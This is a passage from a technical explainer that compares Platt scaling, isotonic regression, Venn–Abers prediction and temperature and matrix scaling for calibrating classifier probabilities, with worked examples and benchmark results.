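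It may also explain part of their finding that correction often fails to help strong models. TabICL, a foundation model for tables, had a better average rank on log-loss without correction than with any of the five corrections they tried. So did two tree-based models, CatBoost and the Explainable Boosting Machine. *CalArena* corrected frozen models and found a small average gain for modern tabular networks, including two versions of TabICL. The *CalArena* result is more relevant to an engineer who already has a separate calibration set.

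### Language models

Neither study covers language models. Berta and colleagues list them among the models their benchmark does not yet include. They add that next-token prediction has so many classes that only a few correction methods would be practical.

Judging whether a finished answer is correct is a two-class problem, so both methods can be applied to a language model's confidence in its answer. But the results for image and tabular networks may not carry over, so an engineer would have to test both methods on the model in question. For example, if a model states its confidence only in steps of 10%, from 0% to 100%, isotonic regression would have at most 11 blocks, however large the calibration set is, which limits how badly it can overfit. Platt scaling on logits would need a finite substitute for the infinite logit of a stated 100%.

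### The 1,000-example rule

Much of the usual advice about data size comes from a 2005 study by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana. They fitted both methods to calibration sets that doubled in size from 32 to 8,192 cases, and measured squared error averaged over eight problems. Platt scaling did better for all nine kinds of model plotted when the calibration set had fewer than about 200 to 1,000 cases. With 1,000 or more, isotonic regression did at least as well. Neural networks gained little from either method at any size, and small calibration sets increased their error.

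The scikit-learn guide, citing the 2005 study, advises that isotonic regression will perform as well as or better than Platt scaling when there are more than about 1,000 examples.

The evidence for the rule is narrower than that wording suggests. The learning curves measured squared error, so they don't show how the methods compare on log-loss. The 2005 networks were small and already well calibrated. The study also probably used probabilities as the input to Platt scaling for its networks, which would have put Platt scaling at a disadvantage.

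More recent results don't fit the rule well. In the forest-cover test by Phelps and colleagues, isotonic regression scored worse than Platt scaling on logits even with about 6,400 calibration cases, though on only one split. *CalArena* points in the same direction, but its averages combine calibration sets of different sizes, so they can't show at what size the better method changes. Its published index lists the size of every calibration set, so the results could be analyzed by size.

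When one class is rare, the total number of examples can also be misleading, and the number in the rarer class is more informative. If 1% of cases are positive, a calibration set of 1,000 has about 10 positives, and that count would typically vary by about 3 by chance.

### Why the crossover point varies

Platt scaling estimates only two numbers, so random variation in the data affects it little, but its curve may have the wrong shape. Sinaga and Nair (2025), in *Calibration Meets Reality*, prove that the fitted slope and shift converge to their true values as the data grow. The theorem's only stated condition is that the true probability rises with the score, but the proof also assumes that the true curve is a sigmoid. If it isn't, the fit converges to the best available sigmoid, which leaves a bias that more data will not remove.

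Isotonic regression has no such bias as long as the true probability never falls as the logit rises. But its estimates are noisy, because each block's value depends only on the examples in that block.

A simplified calculation shows why isotonic regression's error shrinks at the $n^{-2/3}$ rate mentioned earlier. Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a run of $m$ neighboring examples out of $n$ shares one value. The share of positives in the run has a variance of about $1/(6m)$, because $p(1-p)$ averages 1/6. The true probability also rises by about $m/n$ from one end of the run to the other, so using a single value adds an average squared error of $(m/n)^2/12$. The total is

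$$\frac{1}{6m} + \frac{m^2}{12n^2},$$

which is smallest at $m = n^{2/3}$. With 1,000 examples, the best run length is 100. At the best length, the total error is proportional to $n^{-2/3}$.

Isotonic regression uses the data to choose which runs of neighboring scores share a calibrated value. In this setting, with $n$ calibration examples, large-sample theory predicts an average squared error of about $0.195\,n^{-2/3}$ for isotonic regression and about $0.32/n$ plus the squared bias for Platt scaling on logits.

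The table shows these as typical errors in percentage points (the square root of the average squared error). The middle column uses the network from earlier whose positive logits were right but whose negative logits were twice as far from zero as they should be. If the true probabilities are evenly spread, the best sigmoid for that network has a typical error of 3.7 points.

| Calibration examples | Platt, true curve is a sigmoid | Platt, uneven network | Isotonic regression |
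|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.7 | 6.8 | 9.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.6 | 3.7 | 2.0 |

If the true curve is a sigmoid, Platt scaling is more accurate at every sample size. For the uneven network, isotonic regression becomes more accurate than Platt scaling at about 1,400 examples. These figures are large-sample approximations, so the row for 100 examples is only rough.

The same formulas give the crossover point for other amounts of bias:

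| Typical error of the best sigmoid | Isotonic regression catches up at about |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 500 examples |
| 4 points | 1,000 examples |
| 3 points | 2,600 examples |
| 2 points | 9,500 examples |
| 1 point | 80,000 examples |

The 1,000-example rule is about right for squared error when the best sigmoid is typically off by 4 percentage points, or nearer 3 if most predictions lie close to 0 or 1, as they do for many networks. When a sigmoid fits well, isotonic regression may need tens of thousands of examples to match Platt scaling. Engineers rarely know in advance how well a sigmoid will fit, which is a good reason to measure both methods on the network itself.

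### Comparing the methods on one's own network

A fair comparison scores both methods on the same examples, none of which were used for fitting. If labeled data are too scarce for separate calibration and test sets, cross-fitting makes better use of them. The engineer splits the held-out examples into, say, five parts, fits both maps on four, scores them on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been used once for scoring. Both classes should appear in every part. This takes very little computing because the network stays frozen. After choosing a method, the engineer can fit the final map to all the held-out examples.

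With ten parts, cross-fitting on the ten running examples means leaving out one at a time, as in the earlier check of isotonic regression. The table adds Platt scaling and log-loss:

| | Brier score | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected network | 0.169 | 0.496 |
| Platt scaling, softened targets | 0.224 | 0.646 |
| Platt scaling, plain labels | 0.246 | 0.975 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.315 | infinite |

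Every correction does worse than leaving the network's confidence uncorrected. The softened targets help most on the positive example at −2. Without that example, the plain-label fit becomes so steep that it gives the example a probability of 0.005, compared with 0.17 from the softened fit.

The table also shows why the uncorrected network belongs in the comparison, because an engineer who compared only the two corrections would have picked Platt scaling and made the probabilities worse.

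To check whether the gap between the methods could be due to chance, the engineer first subtracts one method's penalty from the other's for each example. A paired bootstrap then resamples these differences with replacement, keeping the sample size the same, and records the average. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages gives an approximate interval for the gap. If several examples come from the same patient, the engineer should resample whole patients instead of single examples, or the interval will be too narrow.

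Pairing matters because both methods tend to do badly on the same hard cases. On the ten examples, isotonic regression's Brier score is 0.092 worse than softened Platt scaling's. The standard error of this gap is 0.067 with pairing and 0.14 without it. Ten examples are too few for a reliable bootstrap, but even the smaller standard error leaves the ranking uncertain. Isotonic regression was closer to the label on six of the ten examples, but scored worse on average because of large errors on the others.

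Scoring both methods on the same test cases helps more when their outputs are similar. Suppose the outputs typically differ by 4 percentage points and one method's Brier score is better by 0.001, the average gap on *CalArena*'s modern tabular networks. If the true probabilities are spread evenly, about 4,300 shared test cases make this gap twice its standard error. With separate test sets, each method would need about 310,000 cases. A few hundred test cases will probably give an inconclusive result unless one method is much worse.

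The bootstrap should be run for both scores, but a single infinite log-loss penalty makes most of the bootstrap averages infinite, because any given example appears in about 63% of the samples. One option is to limit how close a probability can get to 0 or 1, but the choice of limit affects the result. If one case in 1,000 is a confident mistake at the limit, it adds 0.014 to the average log-loss with a limit of one in a million, and 0.035 with a limit of $10^{-15}$. The limit is best fixed before looking at the scores and reported with the number of cases that reached it.

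This bootstrap holds the fitted maps fixed, so it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of calibration examples, which is larger for isotonic regression than for Platt scaling. Repeating the whole comparison with several random splits shows roughly how much that uncertainty affects the result.

It also helps to fit both methods to random subsets of the calibration data, for example 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples, and score every fit on the same test set. If isotonic regression scores worse at the largest size but is still improving, while Platt scaling has leveled off, collecting more labels might reverse the ranking.

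## Why does isotonic regression do so badly on log-loss, and can it be repaired?

Isotonic regression assigns each block a probability equal to the fraction of its calibration examples that are positive. If the example with the highest logit is positive, its value starts at 1, and the algorithm never lowers it because no example below it can have a higher value. The top block therefore gets a probability of exactly 1. Likewise, the bottom block gets exactly 0 whenever the example with the lowest logit is negative.

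In the running data set, the top block consists of the positives at logits of 2, 3 and 4. Suppose a new case has a logit of 3.5 and turns out to be negative.

| | Probability | Log-loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected network | 0.971 | 3.530 | 0.942 |
| Platt scaling, plain labels | 0.920 | 2.523 | 0.846 |
| Isotonic regression | 1 | infinite | 1 |

If isotonic regression assigns probability 0 to an outcome that occurs, that one mistake in a test set of 1,000 cases adds 0.001 to its average Brier score but makes its average log-loss infinite. Fitting the map by log-loss instead of squared error wouldn't help, because both give the same blocks.

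### How often it happens

The frequency of these mistakes depends little on the quality of the network. Suppose the calibration set has $N_-$ negative examples, and a new negative case comes from the same distribution. If no logits are tied, the new case is equally likely to take any rank among the $N_- + 1$ negatives, so it outranks all the others with probability $1/(N_-+1)$. It then usually lands in the top block and gets a probability of 1, with the exceptions mostly falling in the gap just below the block. The same argument applies to positive cases at the bottom.

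With $n$ calibration examples, isotonic regression therefore assigns probability 0 to the true outcome in roughly $2/n$ of new cases. A test set as large as the calibration set contains about two such cases on average, and the chance of at least one is about 75%, rising to about 99% for a test set ten times as large.

Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015) point out in *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees* that isotonic regression is almost certain to have an infinite log-loss as the test set grows. In one of their experiments on census data, with 1,000 calibration examples and almost 44,000 test cases, its log-loss was infinite for all six kinds of model. By the ranking argument, a model without tied scores had only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of a finite log-loss.

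### A finite log-loss depends on the software

Published comparisons still often report a finite log-loss for isotonic regression because scoring software usually clips probabilities, moving any value too close to 0 or 1 to a fixed limit. The table gives the penalty for one confident mistake at several limits.

| Limit | Where it applies | Penalty | Added to the average of 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
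| $2.2 \times 10^{-16}$ | scikit-learn since version 1.2, double precision | 36.0 | 0.0360 |
| $10^{-15}$ | scikit-learn before version 1.2 | 34.5 | 0.0345 |
| $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ | scikit-learn since version 1.2, single precision | 15.9 | 0.0159 |
| $10^{-7}$ | for comparison | 16.1 | 0.0161 |

According to the reference page for scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.log_loss*, version 1.2 replaced the fixed limit of $10^{-15}$ with the machine precision of the predictions' data type. The old limit could fail to prevent an infinite penalty in single precision, where $1 - 10^{-15}$ rounds to exactly 1. But with the new limit, the penalty for the same mistake more than doubles if someone saves the predictions in double precision instead of single. scikit-learn also deprecated the setting for choosing another limit in version 1.3 and scheduled its removal for 1.5, so an engineer who wants a different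 limit has to clip the probabilities before scoring them. The R code in mlr-org's *classif logloss* (2024) still clips at $10^{-15}$ by default.

The choice between single and double precision can change which method ranks higher. Suppose isotonic regression's average log-loss on 1,000 cases is 0.025 lower than Platt scaling's, not counting one confident mistake like the one at 3.5. With that mistake included, isotonic regression still leads by about 0.012 in single precision but trails by about 0.009 in double precision.

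A few clipped cases may explain some published results. In *Spline-Based Probability Calibration*, Lucena (2018) calibrated a random forest that predicted deaths in hospital, using about 12,000 cases for calibration and about 12,000 for testing. Isotonic regression raised the log-loss from 0.2525 to 0.2592. If Lucena's software clipped probabilities at $10^{-15}$, two or three test cases wrongly given a probability of 0 or 1 would account for the whole increase, and we would expect about two from the ranking argument.

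The same uncertainty affects *CalArena*. Berta and colleagues report finite averages for isotonic regression, so their software must have clipped the predicted probabilities, but they don't give the limit. The sign of a large negative result is informative, but its size depends partly on the clipping limit.

### Is the penalty deserved?

The case for the penalty is that a probability of 1 rules out the other outcome entirely, and three examples cannot support that. Even if only 37% of cases in that region were positive, all three would be positive about 5% of the time. Vovk and Petej (2012), in *Venn-Abers Predictors*, call log-loss the most fundamental loss function because the total over a test set is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the whole sequence of outcomes. If the model gave zero probability to something that happened, it gave zero probability to the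 entire sequence. On this view, the infinite loss is correct because the data have refuted the model.

The argument against the infinite penalty is that the 1 is just a raw frequency from a small block, not a deliberate claim of certainty, and for many decisions it has the same effect as 0.92. An infinite score also hides everything else about the predictions, since a map with one such mistake gets the same average as a map with fifty. In the census experiment, isotonic regression's Brier score for the neural network was 0.1144, only about 1% worse than Platt scaling's 0.1131 (both converted to the scale used here). Vovk and colleagues report the Brier score partly because it still allows comparisons when a method assigns a probability of 0 or 1 and turns out to be wrong.

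Both arguments seem partly right. The probability of 1 is an error because the calibration data don't justify it, and anyone who treats it as certain could be badly misled. But we can learn almost nothing from an infinite average log-loss about how good the rest of the map is. It makes more sense to repair the end blocks than to stop using log-loss, because the repairs take little work.

### Choosing a limit

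The simplest repair is to clip the corrected probabilities at a limit that reflects the evidence. The IsotonicRegression class in scikit-learn can do this through its settings for minimum and maximum output.

Suppose 1% of the cases in the top block are really negative. The table shows the expected log-loss per case in that block for different limits.

| Highest probability allowed | Expected log-loss |
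|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.127 |
| 0.99 | 0.056 |
| 0.999 | 0.070 |
| 0.9999 | 0.092 |
| $1 - 10^{-15}$ | 0.345 |

The best clipping limit equals the true frequency, but a limit ten times too close to 1 adds only 0.014 to the log-loss. The limit therefore doesn't need to be precise, as long as it is nowhere near the defaults in scoring software. Those defaults exist to avoid taking the logarithm of zero and are far too extreme to serve as estimates of risk.

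Vovk and colleagues call clipping an ad hoc solution, and a single limit does apply equally to every end block, regardless of how much evidence the block contains. A block of 5,000 positives justifies a higher probability than a block of three positives.

Clipping also changes only the most extreme probabilities. This matters little after isotonic regression, which has already corrected the rest, but it makes clipping alone a poor substitute for calibration. Lucena notes that entrants in machine learning competitions often clipped their networks' outputs to improve log-loss. On a CIFAR-10 network, the best of four clipping levels lowered log-loss from 0.436 to 0.415, while a smooth calibration curve lowered it to 0.363. The comparison gave clipping an advantage, because Lucena chose the best level after seeing the test scores.

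### Adding examples to the blocks

A limit can depend on the evidence if the engineer adds one imaginary positive and one imaginary negative to every block. A block with $m$ positives out of $k$ then gets

$$\frac{m+1}{k+2},$$

which is Laplace's rule, the same rule that Platt used to soften the labels. In the running data set, the four blocks change from 0, 1/3, 1/2 and 1 to 0.25, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8. The new negative at 3.5 now has a log-loss of 1.61.

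This repair can put blocks out of order. If a block with 8 positives out of 10 comes just before a block with a single positive example, their values change from 0.8 and 1 to 0.75 and 0.67. Running pool-adjacent-violators again would fix the order. The repair also pulls every block toward 0.5, which is a poor guess when one class is rare. A bottom block of 50 negatives gets a probability of 1.9%, which is far too high if the true rate there is 0.1%.

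Vovk and colleagues mention in a footnote, but don't test, a neater version that a reviewer suggested. It adds two imaginary examples to the calibration set, a negative with a logit of $+\infty$ and a positive with a logit of $-\infty$. The ordinary algorithm then merges the imaginary negative with the positives at the top, so a block with three positives out of three becomes three out of four, or 0.75. The resulting probabilities never decrease as the logit rises, and in a large calibration set the change is usually confined to the ends. This takes a couple of lines in existing code, using finite logits of very large magnitude in place of the infinite ones. If the software interpolates, it should use the nearest block's value for any logit between the real examples and the imaginary ones.

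### Centered isotonic regression

Another possible repair is to smooth out the flat blocks, which are isotonic regression's most obvious flaw. In *Centered Isotonic Regression*, Oron and Flournoy (2017) developed a version without most of these blocks for medical dose-response studies, where researchers usually expect a higher dose to have a strictly greater effect.

Centered isotonic regression places each block's value at a single point, the average logit of its examples, and joins the points with straight lines. In the running data set, the block with value 1/3 becomes a point at logit −1.17, and the block with value 1/2 becomes a point at logit 0.75. The three examples that shared a probability of 1/3 now get 0.18, 0.35 and 0.39, which preserves the network's ranking.

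Oron and Flournoy also give a statistical reason for centering. When the true curve rises but two neighboring frequencies come out in the wrong order, at least one of them is off by chance. Averaging them removes most of that error if the average is placed at a matching point between the two doses. Isotonic regression instead assigns the average to both doses, which makes it too high at the lower dose and too low at the higher one.

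None of this affects the end blocks. Oron and Flournoy make an explicit exception for runs of 0s and 1s, because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1. The positives at 2, 3 and 4 therefore keep a probability of 1, so the new negative at 3.5 still has an infinite log-loss.

### Venn–Abers prediction

Venn–Abers prediction repairs the ends of the isotonic map by measuring how much one more example could change the fit. For each new case, the method fits isotonic regression twice, once with the case added to the calibration set as a negative and once as a positive. The case's fitted values are $p_0$ and $p_1$, respectively.

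For the new case at 3.5, the calculation goes as follows:

- **Added as a negative.** The labels at logits of 2, 3, 3.5 and 4 are 1, 1, 0, 1. The algorithm merges the first three into a block with two positives out of three, so $p_0 = 2/3$.
- **Added as a positive.** All four labels are 1, so $p_1 = 1$.

The gap between 2/3 and 1 shows how little evidence there is at this logit. Vovk and Petej prefer to keep both numbers for that reason, but scoring requires a single probability $p$. They choose the one that minimizes the worst-case regret, meaning the extra log-loss compared with having used the right member of the pair. The regret is $\ln\frac{1-p_0}{1-p}$ if the case is negative and $\ln\frac{p_1}{p}$ if it is positive. One rises with $p$ and the other falls, so the worst case is smallest where they are equal:

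$$p = \frac{p_1}{1 - p_0 + p_1}.$$

Here the formula gives a probability of $1/(1/3 + 1) = 0.75$, with a regret of 0.288 whether the new label is positive or negative. The new negative then has a log-loss of 1.39 and a squared error of 0.56. The corresponding formula for the Brier score gives a similar probability, 0.72.

The merged probability cannot be 0 or 1. A block that contains the added negative has a share of positives below 1, so $p_0 < 1$, and likewise $p_1 > 0$. Vovk and colleagues show that the merged probability lies between $1/(N_-+2)$ and $(N_++1)/(N_++2)$, where $N_+$ and $N_-$ are the numbers of positive and negative calibration examples. These bounds are also Platt's softened targets. With 500 examples of each class, the log-loss for one case can't exceed $\ln 502$, or about 6.2.

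Within a top block, the method is much like Laplace's rule, except that it leaves out the positives with higher logits than the new case. The merged probability is 0.67 at a logit of 2.5, 0.75 at 3.5 and 0.8 above 4, so the method restores some of the ranking that an ordinary block loses.

The method also guarantees that the probability fitted with the new case's actual label is perfectly calibrated, provided the calibration examples and the new case are independent draws from the same distribution. With that label, the new case is one of $n+1$ interchangeable examples, so it is equally likely to be any member of its block, and the block's value is the share of members that are positive. Nobody knows in advance which of the two probabilities is the calibrated one, and the guarantee doesn't extend to the merged number. But when $p_0$ and $p_1$ are close, the merged number is close to the calibrated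 one.

The original version retrained the classifier twice for every new case, which is impractical for a large network. The 2015 version keeps the network frozen and uses a separate calibration set. It also computes the possible values of $p_0$ and $p_1$ in advance, so each new case needs only a quick search through a sorted list.

### How well the repairs work

The table compares the repairs on the running data set. The last two columns repeat the earlier check that leaves out one example at a time.

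| | Probability at 3.5 | Log-loss if negative | Brier score, left-out examples | Log-loss, left-out examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonic regression | 1 | infinite | 0.315 | infinite |
| Clipped to between 0.01 and 0.99 | 0.99 | 4.61 | 0.311 | 1.248 |
| Two imaginary examples in total | 0.75 | 1.39 | 0.301 | 0.823 |
| Two imaginary examples per block | 0.80 | 1.61 | 0.284 | 0.798 |
| Centered isotonic regression | 1 | infinite | 0.261 | infinite |
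| Venn–Abers | 0.75 | 1.39 | 0.239 | 0.672 |

Centering improves the Brier score but leaves the log-loss infinite. Venn–Abers prediction is the best of the repairs on both scores, but it still does slightly worse than Platt scaling with softened targets (Brier score 0.224, log-loss 0.646) and much worse than the uncorrected network (0.169 and 0.496), so ten examples are too few even when the ends of the isotonic fit are repaired.

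*CalArena* shows a similar pattern on real models. These are average improvements over the uncorrected model, multiplied by 100, with 95% intervals for log-loss:

| | Isotonic | Centered isotonic | Venn–Abers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, image networks | 3.02 | 2.60 | 3.48 |
| Brier, modern tabular networks | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Brier, classical tabular models | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Log-loss, image networks | −23.39 ± 89.15 | −37.54 ± 93.22 | 115.15 ± 61.72 |
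| Log-loss, modern tabular networks | −2.91 ± 4.30 | −3.02 ± 4.17 | 1.28 ± 2.50 |
| Log-loss, classical tabular models | −16.22 ± 16.66 | −16.19 ± 16.62 | 1.62 ± 2.35 |

Centering improved the Brier score on both groups of tabular models, but it did not improve log-loss in any group. Venn–Abers prediction improved log-loss on average in all three groups, where plain isotonic regression had worsened it. On the modern tabular networks, the two methods had almost the same Brier score, so their maps probably differed mainly at probabilities near 0 and 1.

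On the image networks, the log-losses of isotonic regression and Venn–Abers prediction differ by 1.39 per case. If clipped mistakes caused the whole difference, they would make up about 4% of test cases at scikit-learn's double-precision limit, or about 9% at its single-precision limit. We can't tell how many bad predictions contributed to the difference without knowing the limit used.

Venn–Abers prediction had the best average log-loss of all 19 corrections on the image networks, ahead of Platt scaling on logits at 102.37, but the lead is well within the uncertainty of 13 experiments. On the modern tabular networks, Platt scaling was slightly ahead, at 1.39. Berta and colleagues found that Venn–Abers prediction barely improved on the uncorrected tabular models when measured by win rate on the Brier score.

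Manokhin and Grønhaug found a larger advantage on their tabular problems. Venn–Abers prediction lowered log-loss by 14.2% on average, the most of the five corrections they tested, and improved it in 63% of cases. Beta calibration came second, at 13.7%, but had more extreme failures. Venn–Abers more than doubled the average processor time for making predictions, whereas plain isotonic regression left it almost unchanged. For a large network, the extra time per case is probably small compared with running the network.

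## What changes when the network chooses among many classes?

With more than two classes, a correction has to produce a probability for each class, and these must sum to one. Platt scaling extends to this case in several ways. Isotonic regression has no standard many-class form, because "non-decreasing" describes a function of a single number. The usual workaround is to fit a separate two-class correction for each class, which works tolerably with a few classes but badly with a thousand.

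### The two scores with many classes

If the network gives probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ and the true class is $y$, the scores for one case are

$$\text{log-loss} = -\ln p_y, \qquad \text{Brier score} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k - y_k)^2,$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Log-loss ignores how the network divides the remaining probability among the wrong classes, but the Brier score does not. If the true class gets 0.6, the log-loss is 0.511 either way, while the Brier score is 0.24 if two wrong classes get 0.2 each and 0.32 if one of them gets the whole 0.4.

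Some authors divide the Brier sum by $K$, which makes the score much smaller when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes, a forecast of 0.001 for every class scores 0.999 if summed and 0.000999 if averaged. Berta and colleagues don't say which version *CalArena* uses, but one histogram method in their benchmark raised the Brier score on 1,000-class problems by 0.65. They must have used the sum, because the average can't exceed 0.002 with 1,000 classes.

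### One correction per class

One-versus-rest correction has three steps:

1. For each class $k$, relabel the calibration set, with 1 for examples of class $k$ and 0 for all the others.
2. Fit a two-class map $g_k$ from the network's probability $p_k$ to the new labels.
3. For a new case, compute $g_k(p_k)$ for every class and divide each value by their sum.

The calibrator's input should be $p_k$ or its log-odds, not the raw logit $z_k$. With two classes, isotonic regression gives the same fit on the probability as on the logit. With more classes, $p_k$ and $z_k$ can rank cases differently, because $p_k$ also depends on the other logits. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.67, while logits of 2.5, 3 and 0 give it only 0.37, even though its own logit is higher.

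Suppose a calibration set for classes A, B and C contains two groups of 100 examples, and the network gives every example in a group the same output.

| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1:** network | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 |
| True share | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Separate corrections | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| After rescaling | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1 |
| **Group 2:** network | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
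| True share | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Separate corrections | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| After rescaling | 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.667 | 1 |

The map for class A receives the same value, 0.5, in both groups. Of those 200 examples, 60 belong to A, so the map corrects 0.5 to 0.3. The maps for B and C receive different values in the two groups, so they recover the true shares. Isotonic regression and Platt scaling with plain labels both give these corrections.

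Each correction is calibrated for its own class, but dividing by the sum makes all six numbers wrong. In group 1, the top answer also changes from A, which is right half the time, to B, which is right 40% of the time but now has a confidence of 0.5. The division never changes the ranking, so the answer changes because each class has its own curve.

The correction still helps overall. It changes the answer in group 2 from A to C, which raises accuracy over both groups from 30% to 60%. Average log-loss falls from 0.988 to 0.844, but log-loss in group 1, where the network was already calibrated, rises from 0.943 to 0.976.

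The two sums, 0.8 and 1.2, average to 1. The average is always 1 on the calibration set, because both methods make each class's corrected probabilities add up to its number of examples. But the sum varies from case to case, and each class is fitted separately, without accounting for the later division by that sum.

### The top answer or the whole vector

An engineer who needs only the confidence in the network's answer can replace the separate fits with one fit that uses the whole calibration set. The input is the largest probability and the label is whether the answer was right, so this is an ordinary two-class problem. Arad and Rosset (2025), in *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques*, credit this approach to Gupta and Ramdas.

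Correcting only the top confidence gives no information about the other classes. Outputs of (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) get the same corrected confidence, though a doctor choosing a second test might treat them differently. The corrected confidence can also be inconsistent with the network's answer. In the three-class example, the network always answers A with a confidence of 0.5 and is right 30% of the time, so the corrected confidence is 0.3. The other two classes share the remaining 0.7, so at least one of them must be more probable than A.

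Calibrating the whole vector is a stronger requirement, but Arad and Rosset consider it impractical to check directly with more than four classes, because comparing whole vectors with observed frequencies takes so many test examples. Measuring the change in a proper score avoids this problem, but Berta and colleagues caution that methods might rank differently if only the top answer mattered.

### Extending Platt scaling

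The direct extensions of Platt scaling change the logits first and then apply the softmax, so the probabilities sum to one during fitting as well as afterward. With $\mathbf{z}$ for the vector of logits, the three standard versions are:

| | Input to the softmax | Parameters | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | $\mathbf{z}/T$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
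| Vector scaling | $a_k z_k + b_k$ for each class | $2K$ | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Matrix scaling | $W\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}$ | $K(K+1)$ | 110 | 10,100 | 1,001,000 |

Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, so it would keep choosing A in both groups of the example. Vector scaling can give each class its own slope and shift. Applied to the log-probabilities, it reproduces all six true shares, but only with a slightly negative slope for class B. One-versus-rest Platt scaling also has $2K$ parameters, but it fits each class's pair separately. Matrix scaling lets every logit affect every class, so it can learn, for example, that a high logit for "wolf" makes "husky" more likely than the network predicts.

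The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes that matrix scaling amounts to another fully connected layer and may overfit. Guo and colleagues saw it overfit on CIFAR-100, where they had 5,000 calibration images to fit 10,100 parameters. Matrix scaling raised the error rate of a 110-layer ResNet from 27.8% to 38.8% and its log-loss from 1.498 to 2.564. Vector scaling learned nearly the same slope for every class, so it did almost exactly what temperature scaling did.

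Berta and colleagues give a theoretical case for the larger model, matrix scaling, by extending the two-class result for normally distributed logits to many classes. Matrix scaling has exactly the right form if the logits have the same covariances in every class. Otherwise, the correct map also needs squares and products of logits, for a total of $K^3+K^2+K$ parameters. They judged that too many to fit and concentrated on making matrix scaling safe to use.

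Their version, structured matrix scaling, appeared at a 2026 conference. It applies temperature scaling first, then fits

$$\text{softmax}\bigl((I + D + M)\,\mathbf{z}/T + \mathbf{b}\bigr),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $D$ adjusts the slope of each class and $M$ holds the interactions between classes. The fit minimizes log-loss plus a separate penalty on each of $D$, $M$ and $\mathbf{b}$. For a group with $m$ parameters and $n$ calibration examples, the penalty is $\lambda\, m^{\rho}/n^{\tau}$ times the size of the parameters, with fixed default values for $\lambda$, $\rho$ and $\tau$. With little data, the penalties hold all three groups near zero and leave something close to temperature scaling. With more data, the map can depart further from it.

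On a 110-layer ResNet for CIFAR-100, the structured version of matrix scaling lowered log-loss by 0.608, against 0.602 for temperature scaling. Matrix scaling without penalties raised log-loss by 35. This is far worse than the 2017 result, perhaps because the newer software gets closer to the overfitted minimum. On a five-layer LeNet, the structured version had a larger advantage over temperature scaling, lowering log-loss by 0.273 against 0.134. The penalties clearly prevent the large increase in log-loss, but the extra parameters help little on some networks.

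The software implementation can matter as much as the choice between these methods. In tests on 65 tabular data sets, the temperature-scaling code released by Guo and colleagues raised average log-loss by 0.028 because of a convergence problem. Two other implementations of the same one-parameter method lowered it by 0.012 and 0.015. The convergence problem was fixed after Berta and colleagues reported it.

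### The 2017 comparison

Much of temperature scaling's popularity goes back to the tests by Guo and colleagues, who compared it with one-versus-rest isotonic regression and several other methods. These are their results for three ResNets:

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration images per class | 500 | 50 | 25 |
| ECE, uncorrected | 4.60% | 16.53% | 5.48% |
| ECE, isotonic regression | 0.81% | 4.99% | 4.77% |
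| ECE, temperature scaling | 0.83% | 1.26% | 1.86% |
| Log-loss, uncorrected | 0.329 | 1.498 | 0.896 |
| Log-loss, isotonic regression | 0.224 | 1.207 | 1.186 |
| Log-loss, temperature scaling | 0.210 | 1.044 | 0.866 |

With 500 images per class, the two methods were about equal on ECE and close on log-loss. With 25 images per class, isotonic regression barely improved the ECE and made the log-loss worse than with no correction. The number of classes and the number of images per class change together, so we can't separate their effects using this table.

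The comparison also left out one-versus-rest Platt scaling, so it couldn't show whether isotonic regression did badly because of its flexible curve or because it was fitted separately for each class.

### *CalArena*'s many-class results

The newer benchmark fills that gap. One group of experiments covers 20 combinations of an image network and a data set, ranging from a few classes to 200 bird species. Another covers eight networks on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The table gives average improvements over the uncorrected network, multiplied by 100, with 95% intervals.

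| | Brier: image networks | Log-loss: image networks | Brier: ImageNet | Log-loss: ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-versus-rest Platt | 4.52 ± 1.66 | 54.42 ± 24.05 | 0.11 ± 0.29 | 0.90 ± 2.76 |
| One-versus-rest isotonic | 4.16 ± 1.58 | −12.21 ± 61.80 | −1.46 ± 0.52 | −461.61 ± 81.58 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.09 ± 1.60 | 53.69 ± 23.69 | 0.32 ± 0.25 | 4.00 ± 2.06 |
| Vector scaling | 4.83 ± 1.71 | 49.19 ± 30.45 | 0.00 ± 0.32 | −4.28 ± 3.39 |
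| Matrix scaling | −10.12 ± 10.41 | −762.82 ± 611.50 | too slow | too slow |
| Structured matrix scaling | 5.17 ± 1.82 | 57.67 ± 24.40 | too slow | too slow |

On the first group, isotonic regression had a slightly better Brier score than temperature scaling, so fitting each class separately can work with a moderate number of classes. Its weakness there was mainly in log-loss. One-versus-rest Venn–Abers prediction, which avoids probabilities of zero, improved log-loss by 53.16, about as much as temperature scaling did, and its Brier score was nearly the same as isotonic regression's.

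On ImageNet, fitting each class separately hurt even Platt scaling. Its average gains were well below temperature scaling's, and neither was clearly different from zero. It also lowered accuracy by 0.23 percentage points, while isotonic regression lowered it by 1.01 points. Vector scaling with the same kind of penalties as structured matrix scaling improved the Brier score by 0.33 and log-loss by 4.10, about as much as temperature scaling did.

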